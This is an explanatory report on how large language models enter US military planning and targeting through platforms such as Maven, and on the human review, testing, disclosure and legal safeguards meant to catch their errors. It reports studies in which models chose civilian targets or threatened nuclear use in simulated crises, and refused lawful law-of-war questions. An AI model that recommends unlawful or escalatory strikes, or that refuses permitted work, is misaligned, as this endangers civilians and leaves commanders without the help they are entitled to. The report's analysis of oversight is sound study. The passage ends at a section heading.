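# Human review, transparency and continuous validation of language-model outputs in military decision support

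## How do language models reach command decisions, and which safeguards are meant to check them?

A decision-support system is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information and options for a person who formally decides. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, to plot radar tracks or work out fuel loads. In the last few years, some of these systems have come to include large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, answer by predicting likely continuations, and can give different answers to the same question. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are commercial products of this kind. US headquarters now use LLMs to summarise intelligence reports and help write briefs for commanders. LLM output reads well even where it is wrong, so armed forces rely on several safeguards, chiefly human review, testing, disclosure and record-keeping, to catch errors before they lead to orders.

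### From intelligence to an order, from a detection to a strike

A commander's staff does most of the planning, which US Army doctrine divides into seven steps. The staff receives a mission and analyses it, working out what the enemy, terrain, weather and nearby civilians will allow. It develops several courses of action, each a candidate plan with forces, tasks and timing. It plays each one through against the enemy's likely response, compares the results and presents the options to the commander, who picks one. The staff then writes the order.

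Soldiers often call the targeting process the kill chain. For targets that appear at short notice, US doctrine names the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Forces detect a possible target, establish what and where it is, keep watch on it, choose a weapon and obtain approval, carry out the strike, and then examine the result. The process is slower for planned targets. Analysts build a file on each site, check the site against a list of places that forces may not strike, estimate the likely harm to civilians and take legal advice before a commander with the necessary authority approves the target.

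Much of this is reading and writing, which is why an LLM can enter at so many points.

| Stage | What the staff produces | Where an LLM can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | An estimate of enemy, ground and civilians | Summarising reports; retrieving answers from a store of documents |
| Developing courses of action | Several candidate plans | Writing first drafts |
| Comparing courses of action | A ranking with reasons | Scoring the options; arguing for one |
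| Decision and order | A short brief, then the order | Drafting both |
| Finding and developing targets | A file on each site | Summarising what reports contain about a site; picking out patterns in many detections |
| Matching weapons and approving | A proposed weapon, then a commander's approval | Answering questions about the options in plain language |
| Assessment | A damage report | Summarising what observers sent in |

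The early entries are easy to underrate. A commander choosing among three drafted courses of action does not see a fourth that no draft contained, or a report that a summary left out.

### What a language model does, and what it is not

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts well which token comes next across a vast body of text; further training then pushes its answers towards ones that people rate as useful. In use, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ in light of all the text so far, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

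*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The "temperature", *T*, is a setting that changes the probabilities. For example, the text so far might end "the bridge can carry a load, in tonnes, of", and at *T* = 1 the model might give "40" a probability of 55 per cent, "60" 30 per cent and "70" 15 per cent. On average, three runs in ten would then print 60. Halving *T* would reduce that share to about 22 per cent, and with *T* close to zero the software would print 40 practically every time. A low temperature makes the output repeatable but not necessarily true, because if the scores had favoured 60, the software would print 60 just as consistently.

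Answers also shift with the wording of the question, the documents supplied and the version of the model. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents would benefit from summaries. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list had grown to include after-action reviews and even virtual-reality simulations, for no reason they could find. Copilot did well when they gave it a handbook and a mission report to summarise. Their trial was informal and used a model with training data up to October 2023, so it illustrates the variation but does not measure it. Later models are much stronger, but they still generate text by sampling one token at a time.

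Many systems add retrieval, in which software first searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The answer can then draw on reports from that morning, but nothing in the procedure ensures that each sentence of the answer matches a passage.

Image recognition uses a different technology from language models. Engineers train a computer-vision model on labelled pictures, and it returns an object's location and category, such as a box around a truck. Rule-based planning software differs from both. It applies fixed rules to its inputs, for example to compute a march time from distance and speed. The same inputs give the same result, so an engineer can trace a mistake to a rule or to a wrong entry.

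The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, brings these technologies together on one screen, where US commands combine data, manage targets and use AI models. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the US imagery intelligence agency NGA, still describes Maven as a means of detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a separate tool proposes a weapon for each target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that users can compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel.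 These descriptions don't explain how the tool weighs such factors, but planning software made similar calculations long before LLMs. The language models came later, in a layer that lets users ask questions in ordinary English, work with uploaded documents and build their own assistants.

"AI" in a news report about Maven does not necessarily mean an LLM. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. That figure covers the whole platform and does not show how much the language model contributed. The distinction also affects how easily analysts can check the output. CSIS notes that analysts remain responsible for validating the machine's labels and that the platform makes this quick. That is plausible for a yellow box on an image, since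 the analyst can look at what is inside it, but checking a summary of forty reports requires opening the reports.

### What is public about current use

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official cited in Harper's report. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes an agreement that opened the platform to every Marine command, and gives an official figure of about 6 million pages of text processed a day. The Marines now also file their situation reports through a Maven application, whether or not a language model writes any part of them.

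The role of language models inside Maven is much less certain. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that the Pentagon has not said exactly how it deploys AI tools. A source familiar with Anthropic's Claude told CBS that the main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports and flagging relevant items, and that people still drove the targeting. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of an October 2026 BBC report, describes a larger role. Its unnamed sources said that imagery and other data from Maven went into Claude and other LLMs for tasks that included identifying potential targets, and that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for the chain of command. CSIS quotes Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, as saying that LLMs can help analysts interpret an adversary's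 intent and develop courses of action, but his statement does not establish how often staffs use them that way.

These accounts are consistent if "identifying targets" covers both summarising what is known about a site and proposing it for attack. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two is routine. There is also little public information about the quality of the models' outputs. Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, records that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance against Iran. According to CSIS, the claim that LLMs made targeting five times faster comes from an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and it does not address correctness. CBS News could not verify whether Claude played any part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

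Accounts conflict over when Maven stopped using Claude. Claude was the first LLM on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the department ordered its removal after a quarrel with Anthropic over limits on its use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and described personnel using ChatGPT and Grok on the platform. But the BBC's sources said Claude was still embedded in Maven and in use about a week before the Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped. One of these accounts must be wrong or incomplete. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief a week later as saying that the replacement had already happened, but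 he did not say when. The Marine Corps had decided in March not to use Claude within Maven, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton). A unit's access to Maven therefore does not show which model produced its summaries in a given month, and experience with one model is weak evidence about its successor.

Language models also reach staffs through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for general office use, which offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Under a presidential order of September 2026, federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to refer to the same software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon office that supports Maven has adopted the new term in its name. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization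 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have urged the renamed office to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did.

Less is documented outside the United States. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's report *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, NATO bought Maven for its operational headquarters in Europe in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, while Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces. This does not establish which language model, if any, NATO staffs use through Maven. NATO also has a research group on military applications of LLMs, which Johansson and Riihonen describe as following commercial models and looking for uses. In Ukraine's case, Tom's Hardware dates Maven's supply of target coordinates to 2022, before Palantir first publicly demonstrated an LLM layer for defence, so this is not evidence of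 LLM use. Journalists have described Israeli systems in Gaza that scored or listed people and buildings, but those descriptions are not of language models. Chinese researchers with military ties have published work on adapting open LLMs to intelligence tasks, which shows interest but does not establish what tools Chinese commanders have.

### A bridge plan on its way to the commander

A hypothetical case introduces the safeguards. A brigade has to secure a road bridge so that a supply column can cross at dawn. A planner asks the LLM on the brigade's platform for a draft plan. The software retrieves forty reports, and within minutes the LLM produces a tidy three-page draft that describes the enemy, sets out two courses of action and recommends sending heavy vehicles across the bridge from the west.

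The draft has four faults. It lists the bridge's load limit as 60 tonnes, but the engineers' report gives 40. It describes the far bank as clear of enemy forces, based on a patrol report that is eleven days old. It omits a clinic close to its proposed mortar position. It also treats the abbreviation for a battalion as one for a company, a mistake that has appeared in many of the platform's drafts since a contractor changed the model last week.

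**Output validation** is the first check on the planner's draft. It means comparing a particular output with sources, rules or an independent analysis before use, to find claims that don't match the evidence. A reviewer can catch the draft's wrong load limit by looking it up and finding that the correct figure is 40. The problem with the sentence about the far bank is harder to catch because the sentence agrees with its source, an old patrol report. Only the report's date reveals the problem, so the check depends on provenance, the traceable origin and date of each piece of information behind an output. A line-by-line check won't reveal that the draft omits the clinic, but a second analyst who studied the area independently might find it.

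**Human review** means that a person examines a machine's output, and can reject or change it, before anyone acts on it. In the brigade this happens at least twice, when the operations officer reads the draft and when the commander decides. Review is meant to catch errors of judgement and context, such as a plan that is feasible on paper but unwise given conditions on the ground. An officer who has driven that road remembers the clinic. Without that experience, an officer reading the same three pages has no more information than the model had, and may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Review overlaps with validation, but an officer can approve a plan without checking any of its figures.

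**Disclosure** means telling those who receive or depend on a product, when the draft changes hands, that AI helped to make it, and how. It doesn't correct faults in the draft, but it can prevent misplaced trust. Without it, the commander may take the paragraph on the enemy for the intelligence officer's own assessment, or count two briefs as independent support when both came from the same model. Explaining how AI was used matters more than stating that it was used. One US official told Vincent in September that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it "through AI at least once". In that office, an "AI-assisted" label would be no help because it would go on every product. A note that the LLM wrote the enemy paragraph, and that nobody has compared it with the patrol reports, would give the commander something to act on.

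An **audit trail** records inputs, model version, outputs and human actions, starting with the planner's first question, so that a decision can be reconstructed later. If a wrong load limit got through and a vehicle damaged the bridge, an investigator would need to know whether the engineers had mistyped the limit, the search had returned the wrong bridge, the model had produced the number, or an officer had changed it. Asking the model the same question again would not settle this, because the answer may differ, so the record has to be made at the time. It would not prevent the first accident, but it could stop the error from recurring and show who was responsible.

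**Continuous validation** is the repeated testing and monitoring of a system after it is fielded, as its models, data and uses change. It is well suited to catching the misread abbreviation. A reviewer who sees that error once will take it for a slip, but a test team that runs a hundred old tasks with known answers after every change of model will see it repeatedly. Tests from before fielding could not have found it, since the brigade was then using another model. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude showed such systems are "not just plug and play". She was referring to the work of removing a model, but its replacement needs testing for much the same reason, as so many tasks have come to depend on the system. However, a test set may never contain a question about this bridge, so testing can miss errors too.

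### Approving and intervening

Human review takes two forms that official language tends to blur. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" can only intervene in a process that continues unless someone stops it in time. If the bridge plan needs the commander's signature and the commander is asleep, the column waits. But if the platform sends out the movement orders after ten minutes and nobody cancels them, the column moves, with the load limit at 60 tonnes. A distracted or overloaded reviewer therefore causes delay when approval is required and lets errors through when it is not. Requiring approval gives little more protection if the reviewer signs without reading.

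Public accounts of Maven describe human approval of strikes. In CSIS's description, a user selects a weapon and orders the attack, and Anthropic's terms, as CBS News reported them, required humans to make any decision on a military target. Both concern the last step. Manson, whose view GZERO Media (2026) reports, accepts that US commanders make the final decision but argues that the chance to cross-check the steps before it is eroding. Those earlier steps seldom require formal approval. Nobody in the brigade approved the omission of the clinic, and the planner could have intervened only by opening the forty reports that the summary was meant to spare him from reading.

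## What errors must the safeguards catch?

The table sorts the main kinds of error by what would reveal them. An engineer would want to know why the model made the four mistakes in the bridge plan, but a staff with twenty minutes before the briefing needs to know how to notice them. The table also includes several kinds of error that the draft did not contain.

| Kind of error | How it might look in the bridge plan | What would reveal it |
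|---|---|---|
| Invented or misread fact | A load limit of 60 tonnes where the engineers wrote 40 | Opening the source |
| Faithful use of a stale or false input | "The far bank is clear", from an old patrol report | The source's date and origin, or a fresh look at the ground |
| Omitted fact or option | No mention of a ford upstream | Someone who studies the problem without seeing the draft |
| One-sided evidence | Only reports that favour crossing, because the planner asked for those | The wording of the request; a second request for the opposite case |
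| Inconsistent advice | The western approach in one run, the eastern in the next | Asking again, in different words |
| Unlawful or escalatory advice | Shelling a village to deter an ambush | Legal review; someone who can judge the enemy's reaction |
| Refusal of a lawful request | No answer on when sentries may open fire | The user sees it at once |

### When the source is right, and when it is wrong

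An error about a ship's cargo nearly caused a military operation in spring 2026. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises a CNN report based on unnamed sources. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese vessel's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

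CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It's also unclear whether the chatbot invented the nuclear connection or misread something in the manifest. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a shorter account of the same CNN report, attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Ynet attributes it to the chatbot. Both can be right, because the analyst passed on the chatbot's answer as a finished product. The analyst could have checked that answer against the intelligence on the day it appeared. Errors of this kind are the easiest to expose, but this one still got as far as a boarding party. The official format probably helped it get that far, because commanders are used to trusting reports that look like that.

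Checking the report against its sources would not have helped if the manifest itself had been forged. According to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, said in an October 2026 speech that he expects engineers to eliminate hallucinations (false information that a model generates) eventually, but thinks bad data will always be a problem. He may be too optimistic about hallucinations, but he is more likely to be right about data. A better model might flag that a patrol report is eleven days old, if it received the date with the text, but it could not determine what has happened on the far bank since.

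Omissions are hard to find and hard to measure. Researchers who test models for military use have mostly given them a fixed set of answers or actions to choose from, so these tests don't show what a model would leave out if it had to come up with the options itself.

### Evidence supplied on request

A file can mislead even if every item in it is genuine. Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, gave a hypothetical example in an interview in autumn 2026. The Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-linked outlet with an obvious interest in American mistakes, has retold it without connecting it to any actual strike. In the example, a service member suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be linked to military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea rather than to test it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000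 items that seem to support him, but the house may still be the wrong one.

The user in the example asked for records that fit a hypothesis, so the system looked for those and left out the ones that didn't fit. Many of the 15,000 items may also come from a single report that was repeatedly copied and cited, so they cannot count as 15,000 separate confirmations.

Bayes' rule shows why the size of the pile matters so little. Let *E* stand for the fact that the search returned thousands of supporting items. Then:

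odds after the search = odds before × P(*E* | military house) / P(*E* | ordinary house)

Suppose the user initially gives the house a 10 per cent chance of being military. The system searches tens of millions of records of vehicles, calls and images, and on a busy street almost any address will match thousands of them. Suppose it would find that many matches for 99 per cent of military houses and 90 per cent of ordinary ones. The matches are then only 1.1 times as likely for a military house as for an ordinary one, and they raise the probability from 10 per cent to about 11. If a single report of armed men unloading crates at the door were twenty times as likely for a military house, it would raise the probability from 10 per cent to 69. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any search that would have found matches whether or not the house was military.

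Human analysts are prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. But an analyst who collected the material by hand would need weeks and would probably come across some contrary records on the way. The system removes that accidental protection and produces a file that looks thorough. A reviewer who opens twenty of the items will find them all accurate, because the fault lies in the request, which the file may not even contain. One remedy is to ask the same system for evidence that the house is an ordinary home. If it returns another 15,000 items, the original number was weak evidence. Moore's advice, as the Young Journalists Club reports it, is to examine the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before a final decision.

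### Answers that change

Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that statistical AI systems can give substantially different outputs after relatively small changes in input. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports his testimony, which is consistent with the changing list that Johansson and Riihonen got from Copilot.

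Inconsistency can help a reviewer spot errors, because repeating a question takes almost no effort. Take the earlier probabilities for the bridge's load limit: 55 per cent for 40 tonnes, 30 for 60 and 15 for 70. If the planner asks twice, the two answers will differ nearly six times in ten, and he will know to look the figure up. When the two answers match, they will still be wrong about 27 per cent of the time. When three answers match, they will be wrong about 15 per cent of the time. Repetition does not help at a temperature near zero, although rewording the question may still expose a weak answer.

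Unlike a load limit, the choice between two approaches to a bridge may have no single correct answer. If the model recommends the western approach in the morning and the eastern one in the afternoon, both plans may be sound. The danger is that a commander who sees only one will take it for the result of a comparison, when another run would have produced an equally fluent argument for the other.

### Do models know the law of war?

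Legal errors are easier to test than omissions because doctrine supplies the correct answers. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, based on three American sources: the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps teaching material on rules of engagement (a command's orders on when its troops may use force), and the regulation on military ethics. One question describes a target whose destruction will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what mainly constrains the attack. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. Another question asks what an ethics official must do when a colleague wants to know the status of a senior officer's financial disclosure, so a model's overall score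 combines its answers about lethal force with its answers about office procedure.

Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from extracts of the doctrine, and people then checked that the source supported the answer marked correct for each one. The researchers tested a range of models without giving them the doctrine, so the models had to rely on their training. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, averaging 95.4 per cent across twelve subject categories. Mistral 7B, a small open model, did worst with 81.1 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

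A plan can involve many legal judgements, so even a model that scores 95 per cent may often get one wrong. If errors fell at random, it would make at least one error in more than 60 per cent of plans that involve twenty judgements. But some of the "errors" may be disputable. Johns and colleagues had several annotators review a subset of the questions independently, but they do not report how often the annotators agreed. Without that figure, it's hard to tell how much of the remaining 5 per cent is model error.

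Newer models did not do clearly better. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 89.6 per cent and GPT-4o 95.4, but GPT-5 Mini, which is later and smaller, scored 94.3. Gemini 2.5 scored slightly below Gemini 2.0, and three generations of Claude's Haiku model scored between 92 and 94 per cent, with no upward trend. With 519 questions, a score near 95 per cent has a margin of error of roughly two points, and the top nine models lie within 1.5 points of each other, so their order means very little. The test may be too easy to separate good models, in which case it would also hide any progress since.

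Johns and colleagues also ask which stages of a decision models handle worst. They use the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe decisions in combat. They conclude that models are more reliable when observing, as in picking out signs of hostile intent, than when orienting and deciding, which require weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty. That would be worrying for planning, which is largely orienting and deciding. But the paper gives no scores by stage, and its results by category fit the conclusion badly. "Operational moral reasoning", which they class as observing, was one of the weakest categories, and the stronger models did very well on weapons control, which they class as deciding. Their scores support a narrower finding, that models do well with definite rules and less well with questions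 of duty and intent or the treatment of detainees.

Refusals were rare. The paper's table lists 33 among more than 10,000 answers, all from six models. Qwen 3 Next had the most with nine, or 1.7 per cent of its questions, including some on the law of neutrality. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused questions about weapons control, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered filters against violent content. The count is rough because it includes any reply that did not match one of the three options. The paper says DeepSeek R1's refusals covered nine categories, but the table lists only seven.

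These rates may understate the problem in practice. Johns and colleagues screened the questions to avoid violence, so that refusals wouldn't just reflect a sensitive filter, but a real fire plan is full of violent language. Still, a refusal misleads the user less than any other error. It delays the work, but the user knows he has to do it himself. A vague or softened answer to the same question would do more harm, and a multiple-choice test can't detect one.

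### What models choose in a simulated crisis

A question that begins "according to doctrine on civilian harm" specifies which rule to apply, but in a crisis nobody tells the model which rule applies. Researchers therefore also run simulations in which models play governments or commanders and choose actions turn by turn. The Pentagon was already evaluating LLMs in simulated conflicts in 2023, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as nations and selected actions from a catalogue.

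Drinkall measured how often the models violated the legal principle of distinction between civilian and military objects by choosing civilian targets. He counted dual-use targets separately because a power station that supplies both a city and an army base, for example, may be a lawful target. He also scored the civilian harm from the strikes the models chose, using a simulated casualty value.

All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. The average casualty value was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the simulations, it rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short trial would have missed much of the increase.

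GPT-4o tied for the best score on the questions in *ARMOR 2025*, but it was also one of the models that chose civilian targets in Drinkall's crises. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the most likely explanation is that a model can recognise a rule when a question names it and still fail to apply it while pursuing another aim. If so, a high score on a legal test is poor evidence that a model's plans will be lawful. People also fail to apply rules they know, which is one reason armed forces put lawyers in the targeting process instead of relying on an exam the commander once passed.

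Escalation is harder to judge than targeting. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) mentions a preprint from King's College London in which chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons in a war game. A threat is much less serious than a launch, and nuclear powers have made such threats as a matter of policy for decades. Whether a particular threat is a mistake depends on the scenario, how the other side would respond and what experienced people would have chosen in the same position. A lawyer can check a proposed strike against the rules, but to catch a lawful recommendation that escalates needlessly, someone has to think through the opponent's response.

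The King's College result doesn't support the idea that newer models have become cautious. It also doesn't establish that they are more aggressive than the models Drinkall tested, because one study counted nuclear threats and the other counted strikes on civilian objects, in different scenarios. To find a trend, researchers would have to run old and new models through the same crisis with the same instructions.

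### From a test to a command's own system

Drinkall tested publicly available models and does not claim to predict how proprietary systems adapted for military use will behave. Armed forces often use different systems. Defense Llama, for instance, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI has tuned for military planning. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, is meant to draft operations plans and then wargame them automatically, under human oversight. Each system adds its own instructions and documents to the underlying model.

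Those additions could make the model's outputs better or worse. A model that can retrieve the current rules of engagement does not have to answer from memory, and would probably score higher on the questions in *ARMOR 2025*. If it retrieves outdated rules, it may do worse than a model with no documents, and the citation in its answer could make the error harder to notice. Tuning a model on military material might stop it from refusing lawful requests, but it might also make the model more willing to propose unlawful actions. Only tests on the adapted system can show which of these effects occur.

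Test inputs also differ from those in the field. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several sources who say that tools such as Claude sifted data from satellites, intercepted signals and elsewhere during the Iran war and flagged potential targets for commanders. In one question in *ARMOR 2025*, "your unit identifies hostile intent", and the model only has to say how much force the rules then allow. A staff officer looking at flagged detections must first find out whether the intent is hostile. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that *ARMOR 2025* leaves out uncertain sensor data, enemy deception and long-term planning, and they advise against reading a high score as readiness for autonomous use.

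Neither study reports results for Grok, one of the models in use on Maven. *ARMOR 2025* concentrates on small models that could run on equipment in the field, so its results may be a fair guide to the output of a tablet in a vehicle but are a weaker guide to what a large headquarters reads.

The scores also do not establish whether a staff is better off without the model. Johns and colleagues report no results for human officers, who also misread manifests, rely on old reports and forget clinics. A model's score of 95 per cent would be a reason to keep it away from legal advice if military lawyers scored 99 per cent on the same questions, but it might be a reason to have the model check their work if they scored 85 per cent late at night. A fair comparison would have to include the time the model and the officers each needed, and count the errors left after a person reviewed the model's answers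 and after a second officer reviewed the first officer's.

The comparisons between models are more useful than the absolute numbers. The number of civilian strikes a model selects depends partly on how many the catalogue offers, so LLaMA's figure of 3.47 is a poor guide to a real campaign. But LLaMA and Gemini faced the same catalogue, and one chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as the other. If a command replaces the model behind its planning software, the number of civilian strikes in its draft plans may change by as much, and the command can't tell in advance whether it will rise or fall.

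## What do law and policy require, and how far is it carried out?

Officers remain answerable for the strikes they order, even though their command can't predict how a new model will change its draft plans. The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States signed but never ratified the Protocol. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers verification a customary rule that binds every state, and the Pentagon's law of war manual requires American forces to take feasible precautions.

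### Verification is a duty on people

Article 57 doesn't mention software or any other tool, so planners and commanders have the same duty whether a target comes from a scout's radio call, a satellite photograph or a chatbot. A Pentagon official took this view in a statement to Lyngaas, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Passing on an LLM's claim about a building therefore does not count as verifying it.

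The amount of checking required depends on what is "feasible". When Britain ratified the Protocol, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A staff with two days to prepare a strike must therefore check more than a platoon under fire. Better tools may also raise the standard. Before the brigade had its platform, nobody could search forty reports for the word "clinic" in the last minutes before an attack. Now a planner can, so not searching is harder to excuse.

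The law does not punish every mistake. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because CIA officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not list the embassy at its current address. A committee that reviewed the NATO air campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for another agency's wrong information. A faulty LLM summary could mislead people in the same way, with each person reasonably relying on the one before.

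Gary Corn, a former senior Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into the strike on the Minab school would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, and by extension on any AI system used to produce it. That is hard to judge without knowing how often the system is wrong and whether the commander knew it had been used. So testing and disclosure matter to the legal duty, although Article 57 doesn't mention either.

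Article 57 does not cover most of the faults in the bridge plan. The wrong load limit, for example, endangers the brigade's own drivers, and a rule about verifying targets does not protect them. Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but sets no other explicit limit on where AI may be used in the kill chain. More detailed requirements have to come from national policy.

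### Why the main US directive leaves out most decision support

The Pentagon's best-known policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It was still in effect when Lyngaas reported on it during the Iran war, and it does not define "appropriate". The term is vague because a ship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile, while a planned strike on a bunker can wait for a lawyer's review, so one fixed rule would suit neither. The drawback is that almost any arrangement that includes a person can be called appropriate.

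The directive applies to weapon systems. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons can include software that finds and ranks targets for the operator, if that software is part of the weapon. Developers must test these systems realistically, and again after significant changes. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

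A headquarters platform such as Maven is not a weapon, even if its output leads to a strike. The directive may therefore require testing for software that ranks targets inside one missile launcher, but it does not require testing for similar software that supplies targets to fifty.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this gap on an assumption that such systems preserve human judgement because they do not carry out the attack. They argue that the software narrows the choices before the person sees them. They would extend the directive to decision support, name one accountable person for each engagement, and require logs and a legal review. That review would treat the software as a "means or method of warfare". States party to the Protocol must already check that any new means or method is legal before adopting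 it. It's debatable whether a program that summarises reports belongs in that category, but the case is much stronger for one that recommends targets.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. This would require many reviewers. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, former head of US Central Command, has said the command built a system able to handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. If each target had five stages and each review took ten minutes, a thousand targets would need about 830 hours of work a day, or more than a hundred reviewers on eight-hour shifts. A large command could provide that many, but without them, operators would mostly sign off on targets without reviewing them carefully.

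Congress has addressed the problem by focusing on AI models instead of weapons. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team on AI model assessment and oversight, which is to develop a standard assessment framework. The framework could cover the LLMs inside a planning platform. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime, because commands are already using the systems.

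### From ethical principles to an "AI-first" force

The Pentagon also has five principles, adopted in February 2020, for all its AI, including decision support. The AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" includes methods and data sources that people can audit, and "reliable" includes testing throughout a system's life. A 2021 memorandum added six "tenets" of Responsible AI, on matters such as governance, users' trust, requirements and the workforce. In 2022 a plan known as the Pathway set out 64 lines of effort for putting the tenets into practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

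These documents have less force than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's review, called the tenets a memo that the department has signalled people should implement, "not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, carrying an NPR report).

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with new deadlines for development. It also gave Responsible AI a new meaning. According to GAO, the department is now to use models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The strategy did not abolish the tenets, but it directed the Pentagon's AI office to align existing policy guidance with it, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving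 too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

His argument has some merit in wartime, because a slow staff can lose soldiers too. But the Pathway treats Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the grounds that people use what they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". A test that exposes a wrong load limit helps the brigade get its column across the river. The conflict is over time, because the test may take three weeks and the strategy's deadlines give units a reason to skip it.

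### What allies and other states have agreed

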